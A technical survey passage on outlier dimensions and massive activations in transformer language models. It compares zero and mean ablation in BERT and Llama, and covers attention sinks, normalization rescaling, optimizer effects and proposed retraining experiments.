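Harm from zeroing a dimension doesn't show that the dimension carries information about the text. Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 badly damages BERT, but zeroing a dimension that has the same value for every token can also do great damage, even though such a dimension carries no information. Fixing a dimension at its average instead of at zero helps to tell whether it carries information. In many newer models, this mean ablation leaves performance intact, even where zero ablation destroys it. Those results concern extreme values at a few tokens, though, and apparently no one has tried mean ablation on BERT's two outliers.

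### How a model can depend on a constant

Suppose that a hidden vector has 767 ordinary coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and one coordinate that is 50 for every token. The standard deviation of the whole vector is

$$\sqrt{\frac{767+50^2}{768}-\left(\frac{50}{768}\right)^2}\approx 2.06$$

LayerNorm divides by the vector's standard deviation, so when one coordinate is 50, the ordinary coordinates come out with a standard deviation of about 0.49. If we set that coordinate to zero, the vector's standard deviation drops to about 1, and the next LayerNorm leaves the ordinary coordinates about twice as large as before.

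Later layers then work with numbers on the wrong scale. For example, if queries and keys both double, the attention scores quadruple. A token whose score was 1 higher than another's would go from receiving 2.7 times as much attention to about 55 times as much. Removing the coordinate therefore changes how the model handles every token, even though the coordinate had the same value for all of them.

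The effect depends heavily on the outlier's size. If its value were 10 instead of 50, zeroing it would change the other coordinates by only 6 percent. Wei and colleagues measured LayerNorm outputs of about −60 in BERT, so the effect could be large there, at least for some tokens. A constant outlier can also act as a bias term, and zeroing the outlier removes that bias.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that rescaling is the main function of outlier dimensions in newer next-word models. These models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest scaling factor, and $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$ an upper limit on the outlier's own scaling factor. Then the root mean square of the output is at most

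$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

In the example above, $r^2$ is 0.77. If the outlier's scaling factor is close to zero, the limit is about 0.48 times $\lambda_{\max}$, compared with $\lambda_{\max}$ for a vector without the outlier. In one of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, the outlier's scaling factor falls as low as 0.004, while most others are close to 1. The outlier thus shrinks the rest of the vector, and its scaling factor then reduces the outlier itself to almost zero.

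BERT's dimension 381 slightly resembles this pattern, but its small scaling factors, such as 0.19 in layer 11, are far above 0.004. Dimension 308 doesn't fit the pattern because its scaling factors are large in the later layers.

If outliers exist to rescale the vector, a model that can rescale it another way should have smaller outliers. Qiu and colleagues tested this in a 2-billion-parameter model by adding a learned gate after each normalization. The largest value fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. Capping all values at 10 during training without the gate raised the loss to 1.960. A gate that multiplies the whole vector by a single number reduced the outliers about as much as one that scales each dimension separately, which also supports the rescaling account. But a scale that varies from token to token can carry information too, so an outlier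 that rescales the vector isn't necessarily uninformative.

### Removal before fine-tuning and in selected layers

Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed BERT's outliers before fine-tuning, to see whether the model could recover the missing information from its other parameters, and it mostly did. They report an average drop of 1.1 points on GLUE, though the figures in their table average about 1.5. Zeroing the same dimensions after fine-tuning lowered scores by about 22 points on average. On STS-B, the drop was 44.1 points when the outliers were zeroed after fine-tuning and 1.6 when they were zeroed before.

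The largest remaining loss was 2.9 points on CoLA, the grammar test. The model could have lost some grammatical knowledge, but the result comes from a single run, and Puccetti and colleagues found that an intact BERT's CoLA score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, so it might replace lost knowledge. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a BERT with random weights can learn GLUE tasks fairly well. But on the smaller tasks, the model has little opportunity to relearn. STS-B has about 5,700 training pairs, which makes about 360 steps at their settings. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.00005, a parameter can move by only about 0.02 in those steps. Many small adjustments could plausibly correct a wrong scale or a missing bias, but they seem less likely to rebuild knowledge that BERT acquired in pre-training. Most of whatever the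 two dimensions contain is probably either unnecessary for these tasks or available elsewhere in the vector.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the outliers in the last layer alone did as little harm as zeroing them in the first layer, even though BERT predicts hidden words from the last layer's vectors. So the prediction head can work without the two dimensions, but the layers below it may still depend on them.

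Puccetti and colleagues suggest that removing dimension 308 matters less in the last layer because no transformer layer follows it. This fits the rescaling account, in which the harm comes from what later layers compute with badly scaled vectors. It would fit equally well if the middle layers read information from the outliers and passed it on in other dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed dimensions from single late layers, and their results don't distinguish between these explanations either.

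### Classifiers trained without the outliers

Luo and colleagues avoided damaging the model's computation by letting BERT and RoBERTa compute their vectors as usual. They averaged the vectors of each sentence and trained linear classifiers to recognize whether a review was positive or negative, or, for SST-5, to assign it one of five sentiment grades. They then repeated the training with the outliers set to zero. The table gives the best layer's accuracy, in percent, before and after zeroing.

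| Task | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 85.9 / 85.4 | 88.4 / 88.7 |
| IMDB, longer film reviews | 86.8 / 86.4 | 91.5 / 91.6 |
| SST-5, film reviews | 46.2 / 46.1 | 46.9 / 47.0 |

RoBERTa is the more informative case because its outliers, dimensions 77 and 588, are the same two whose removal inside the running model nearly halved its accuracy on MNLI. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks differ, but it suggests that much of the damage arises because later layers process the altered vectors, not because the finished vectors lack anything without those dimensions.

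But many dimensions contain overlapping information, so removing any two might have left accuracy unchanged. The classifiers show that the outliers add almost no information about sentiment beyond what the other dimensions contain, but the outliers could still duplicate some of it. For example, Rudman and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, one high-variance dimension can contain most of the information needed for a task. Luo and colleagues also tested only sentiment, so their results don't show whether the outliers carry grammatical information.

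### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Replacing a dimension with its average (mean ablation) is a better test of whether a model needs the information in it than setting it to zero (zero ablation), because only a dimension's deviation from its average can distinguish one input from another. If a dimension has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, zero ablation changes its value by about 50, while mean ablation changes it by about 1.

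In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two in Llama 2, a family of next-word models from Meta. They studied massive activations, extreme values in a fixed dimension that occur only at a few tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, these appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest has a magnitude of about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

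The researchers changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the computation continue. Setting four values to zero made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Replacing them with their averages over 100 other texts left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values caused no drop in performance.

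Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
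| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Even zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by at most 0.15 in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. If the damage from zeroing measured information, massive activations would carry far more of it in Mistral 7B than in Gemma 3 12B, yet mean ablation shows that neither model needs their variation. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell which models zeroing would harm.

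Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain that the variation matters little because the extreme values at a token keep nearly the same ratios to one another. If they all grow by 5 percent, normalization divides by a number about 5 percent larger, so the result hardly changes. The ordinary dimensions shrink almost to nothing in comparison. Different tokens with massive activations therefore have nearly identical vectors after normalization, which the researchers call implicit parameters of the model. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, so finding one there barely narrows down which token it is.

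*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that the vector of such a token changes little across layers once the massive activation has formed. Models can also learn without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 whose attention had explicit learned biases. It developed no massive activations and performed as well as the ordinary version. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, adding a normalization after each sublayer reduced the largest value in a 7-billion-parameter model from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.8.

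### Extreme values at a few tokens or at most of them

All these mean ablations concern massive activations, which occur at a few tokens. The experiments on BERT and RoBERTa and the gating experiments of Qiu and colleagues concern dimensions that are extreme at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues treat the two as separate phenomena. One Llama 2 model had 10 dimensions that were large at many tokens and another had 25, and none of these was a massive-activation dimension.

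BERT's outliers seem to be the kind that are extreme at most tokens, because Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in up to 95 percent of tokens. However, Qiu and colleagues write that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations. The two categories can overlap. In Qwen3-235B, a much larger next-word model, Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most others.

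The distinction matters because an outlier that is extreme at most tokens has a separate value for almost every word, and its deviations from the mean could carry information about those words. In BERT, the values of dimensions 308 and 381 vary with token frequency and the attention a token receives. Zeroing both dimensions removes the vertical attention pattern. Mean ablation might therefore harm BERT more than it harms Llama.

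### Mean ablation in BERT

Kovaleva et al. and Puccetti et al. both set dimensions 308 and 381 to zero, and there seems to be no published mean ablation of either dimension. Mean ablation would be easy to do by changing the same LayerNorm parameters as in zero ablation, but setting each bias to the dimension's average output in that layer instead of to zero.

Mean ablation can set a dimension to a value that no token has. If a dimension is 10 for half of the tokens and −10 for the rest, its average is 0, and mean ablation becomes the same as zero ablation. Swapping the dimension's values between randomly chosen tokens would avoid this problem. Another test could give [CLS] and [SEP] their own averages, much as Owen and colleagues used separate averages for the first token and later ones. If this prevented most of the damage, BERT would mainly need the outliers to distinguish its special tokens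 from other tokens.

If BERT's loss hardly rose after mean ablation, most of the harm from zeroing would come from removing the dimensions' average values. The dimensions might still carry some information, but BERT wouldn't need it to predict hidden words. If the loss rose nearly as much as after zero ablation, BERT would need the variation in the dimensions' values, and the next step would be to find out what that variation represents.

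Researchers could look for linguistic information by training probes for properties such as tense, part of speech and syntactic tree depth on BERT's vectors before and after mean ablation. The probes should exclude dimensions 308 and 381, so that any drop in accuracy reflects what later layers failed to compute without the variation in those dimensions. If accuracy dropped for only a few grammatical properties, that would be good evidence that the outliers carry linguistic information that BERT uses. A similar drop for every property would look more like general damage. If BERT's loss rose but the probes did as well as before, the variation would probably matter for something else, such as token frequency or attention to [SEP].

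## Can the position, frequency and training explanations all be true?

The explanations are mostly compatible because they answer different questions. Adam and normalization help explain why extreme values fall on single dimensions, while token position and frequency help explain which tokens have larger or smaller values there. Chance seems to determine which dimension becomes the outlier. The explanations conflict only if someone treats one of them as complete, and some models have outliers even though they lack one of the proposed causes.

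### Four questions in one

"What causes outliers?" combines four questions, and evidence on one of them often says little about the others.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Why do extreme values fall on single dimensions? | Adam and separate scaling factors treat each dimension separately |
| Which dimension becomes the outlier? | Chance, through the starting weights and the course of training |
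| What do its values reflect? | Position, token frequency, or whether a token is special |
| What does the model use it for? | Steering attention, rescaling vectors, favouring common words |

For example, suppose a model marks [CLS] by giving its vector a large component in some direction. The position of [CLS] may explain why the component exists, and the optimizer can explain why it falls on one dimension, but neither can explain both.

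### What the model gains from an outlier

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a likely use for outlier values in BERT and in image models. An attention head with nothing useful to contribute can give most of its attention to a token such as [SEP] and keep that token's contribution to the output close to zero. To give one of 100 tokens 99 percent of the attention, a head must score it about 9.2 higher than each of the others, which is easier with an extreme value. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort traced outliers to this behaviour in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023). They also trained BERT with a modified softmax that lets attention weights reach exactly zero. This model had much smaller outliers and predicted hidden words about as well as standard BERT.

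This could account for part of the correlation with frequency. Separators and full stops are common, but they also carry little meaning, which makes them convenient tokens for an attention head to attend to when its function doesn't apply to the input.

An extreme value may also help during training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, start from the fact that attention weights also determine how gradients flow back. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

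$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and their gradients agree, the sum is 500 times as large as a single gradient. Normalization divides the gradient it passes back by the size of the vector, so a massive activation at the first token shrinks this sum. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by weakening the gradients of small value vectors without changing what the model computes from a given set of weights. Massive activations shrank, but the heavy attention to the first token largely remained.

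Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are necessary. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave next-word models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. At equal loss, the models rebuilt the outlier inside that channel, and pressure to make the channel sparse strengthened the outlier. Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization and lost no performance, so they consider them a by-product of the architecture. Both findings can hold if models use massive activations where the design makes them helpful and another method where it doesn't.

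### Outliers without a learned position table

The best evidence that position embeddings can produce extreme values comes from GPT-2. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first position embedding has very large values on a few dimensions after it passes through the first feed-forward sublayer. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token 56.3 percent of their attention on average. When they replaced the first position embedding with the second, this fell to 1.7 percent. Blanking out the first token's word embedding left it at 56.1 percent, so this attention in GPT-2 depends on the token's position rather than on the word. The same test would be harder to interpret in BERT, where the first token is always [CLS].

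But Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that other architectures lack parts of this mechanism and still direct attention to the first token. Seven of the eight decoders that Macocco and colleagues studied encode position by rotating queries and keys, which adds nothing to the hidden vectors, yet all seven have last-layer outliers. OPT, the only one of the eight with a learned position table, has the fewest outliers.

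*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared position schemes in small Llama-style models. Without position encoding, 20 percent of attention heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of the attention on average. With a learned position table, 33 percent did, and the loss was almost the same (3.81 without position encoding, 3.79 with the table). These figures measure attention rather than extreme values, but they are consistent with Kaul and colleagues' finding that a GPT-2 trained without position encoding still had outliers.

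Decoders therefore don't need a learned position table to develop outliers, though position itself may still matter, since they can infer it without one.

### Images, proteins and audio

If outliers depended on a skewed distribution of words, models without words shouldn't have them. Vision Transformer has no vocabulary and reads an image as a grid of small squares. The table gives its accuracy in Puccetti and colleagues' test on 100 kinds of image.

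| Removed dimensions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5 |
| 759 | 92.3 |
| 187 | 90.5 |
| Both | 84.9 |
| Two random dimensions | 92.4 |

Removing both dimensions from Vision Transformer lowered its score by 7.6 points, more than three times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Outliers whose removal harms a model can therefore arise without a skewed vocabulary, although some kinds of image patch, such as plain sky, are also much more common than others. The result is consistent with the position explanation, because Vision Transformer has a learned position table and a [CLS] token.

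Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in the protein model ESM or the audio model Wav2Vec, and attributed this to the models' vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. However, *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) reports values above 400 in the middle layers of ESM2, a newer protein model with a similarly small vocabulary. This casts doubt on the explanation, since a small vocabulary evidently doesn't prevent extreme values. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Puccetti's group looked for extreme parameters whose removal damages the model, while the later study looked at the largest values in the hidden vectors, which may occur at only a few tokens.

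The same study found no massive activations in its own protein model, which uses Mamba, a design that carries a running summary along the sequence instead of using attention. The model was also trained with AdamW and has normalization layers, so the two together don't always produce massive activations. Attention may also be needed, though Mamba differs from a transformer in other ways too.

Wav2Vec may have a shared direction without an outlier dimension. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model tested, including wav2vec 2.0. He and colleagues' identity shows that such similarity can be spread over many dimensions. Another speech model, Whisper, has the attention pattern that often accompanies outliers. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization*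 (2024) found that heads in Whisper's decoder put most of their attention on a marker token with very small values. But that decoder outputs text, so it has a large vocabulary and can't be used to test the explanation for Wav2Vec.

### Chance picks the dimension

MultiBERT seed 1, a retrained BERT-base, has its outliers at dimensions 218 and 674 instead of the original's 308 and 381. Luo and colleagues also note that retraining RoBERTa from different starting weights produced different outlier dimensions. Neither word order nor word frequency favours one index over another, so they can't explain which dimensions become outliers.

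Puccetti and colleagues examined saved copies of the MultiBERT model over two million training steps and found the same two outlier dimensions, 218 and 674, throughout. They fine-tuned each copy on MNLI, then removed the outliers. Removing 674 alone did no clear damage. Removing 218 did damage from about 80,000 steps onward, and the damage grew until about one million steps, when the full model reached 83.5 percent accuracy. Over the next million steps, the full model gained only about one more point, while accuracy without 218 slowly recovered, with large swings between neighbouring copies. So outliers can become less critical late in training, even though they stay in the same dimensions.

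The last-layer outliers of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model took much longer to stabilize. Macocco and colleagues found 38 after 4,000 training steps, but only 11 of those were still outliers at the end of training. Of the 21 they found after 64,000 steps, 18 were. This later development is another reason to treat them as distinct from BERT's outliers.

### How massive activations grow and compete

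In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (October 2026), McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos followed massive activations throughout training. They trained next-word prediction models with 51 to 380 million parameters and analysed saved copies of Pythia models. They measured the token that attracts the most attention, usually the first.

Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, each had their largest values at a different dimension (357, 110 and 424). No dimension was among the top three in more than one model. In the standard model, the three dimensions with the largest values at the end of training, at step 143,000, had been the top three since about step 4,000.

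McClendon and colleagues explain the growth as a contest between Adam and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For the weights $w$ that write into a dimension, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\tilde g+\lambda w)$$

where $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The weights grow as long as the gradient pushes them outward harder than decay pulls them back. Suppose that the activation's size $m$ is proportional to the size of these weights, and that the outward push weakens as $c/m$. Growth then stops when

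$$\frac{c}{m}=\lambda m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Quadrupling the weight decay should halve the peak, and experiments with different values of $\lambda$ came close to this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction in a 7-billion-parameter model, where training without weight decay raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275.

This balance depends on Adam. In Pythia, the relative outward push from the raw gradient was about 0.0001, far below the decay strength of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeded 0.01 for the large dimensions but stayed near zero for random ones. This supports the view that Adam turns small, steady gradients into large values.

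Large dimensions also gain at one another's expense. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three's share of the token's squared length grew from 55 to 99 percent, while others shrank. The study could not determine why some stay large. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three reduced attention to the token by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08. The three can evidently replace one another, as BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 may do.

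Not all of this carries over to BERT. The random but lasting choice of dimension does, as MultiBERT shows. Adam's role plausibly does too, since BERT's training also used Adam. The account of what limits growth fits less well:

- Google's training code for BERT exempts LayerNorm parameters and biases from weight decay, so decay can't directly limit the extreme parameters of 308 and 381.
- BERT rescales its main vector after every sublayer, so values can't build up across layers as they do in Pythia. Gu and colleagues found that in decoders with BERT's arrangement, massive activations appear before LayerNorm and not in the hidden vectors that come out of it.
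- The study measured a single token per text, whereas BERT's outliers are extreme at most tokens.

### The retraining experiments compared

Each row of the table gives one figure without the change and one with it. The studies measure outliers differently, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Change in training | Did outliers vanish? | Was the model as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
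| Luo and colleagues | RoBERTa without position embeddings | Yes | No: perplexity 4.3 / 354.0 |
| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2 without position encoding | No: kurtosis 264 / 283 | Nearly: perplexity 26.9 / 27.4 |
| Puccetti and colleagues | BERT-medium with half of common tokens replaced | Mostly: worst removal costs 12.7 / 2.4 points | No: accuracy 79.6 / 76.8 |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | BERT with weights that can reach zero | Mostly | Yes |
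| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2 with SGD and momentum instead of Adam | Yes: kurtosis 140 / 5.0 | Yes, after eight times as long: perplexity 26.6 / 25.3 |
| He and colleagues | Next-word model with SOAP instead of AdamW | Nearly: kurtosis 61.4 / 5.1 | Yes: perplexity 15.4 / 14.8 |
| He and colleagues | Next-word model without standard normalization | Mostly: peak kurtosis over 1,000 / about 20 | Yes: perplexity 13.9 / 13.9 |
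| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Llama-style model with DynamicTanh | Mostly: largest value 3,818 / 153 | Yes: perplexity 10.1 / 10.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-style model with weaker value gradients and smaller values | Mostly | Yes: similar benchmark scores |

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that limits each dimension separately, so one extreme value can't shrink all the others.

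Changing the optimizer, the normalization or the attention function can remove most of the outliers and still leave a good model. Removing position embeddings or flattening token frequencies has removed most of them only in models that became worse. The evidence for the training explanation is therefore stronger, but this doesn't refute the other two, because nobody has tested them as fairly in BERT. Most of the successful changes were also made in next-word models. The exception is Bondarenko's BERT, which suggests that the outliers are tied to how attention heads stay idle, and this isn't central to any of the three explanations.

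### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this decisively by training BERT-sized models while varying four factors independently: a learned position table or rotated queries and keys, normal or flattened token frequencies, separate scaling factors or a single one, and AdamW or SOAP. Training each of the 16 combinations with three random seeds would produce 48 models. Luo and colleagues needed about 35 hours on four A100 GPUs per model, so the experiment would take about 6,700 GPU-hours. Researchers should compare saved copies of the models at equal loss instead of after the same number of steps.

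The hardest part is flattening the frequencies without corrupting the text. One solution would be to split common tokens into interchangeable copies. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the text and each occurrence is randomly replaced with one of 500 copies, each copy makes up about 0.01 percent and every sentence keeps its meaning. Adding up the probabilities of all the copies would make the losses comparable. The model might learn that the copies are equivalent, so this would test the effect of token frequency more than word frequency.

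For each model, researchers should measure how extreme the largest dimensions are and whether any direction in the hidden vectors tracks position or frequency. If SOAP removed the outlier dimensions but left such a direction in place, the optimizer would explain the outliers and the text would explain the direction. If flattening the frequencies removed the outliers even with AdamW, without making the model worse, frequency would be a cause of the outliers. If replacing the learned position table with rotated queries and keys did the same, the table would be a cause.
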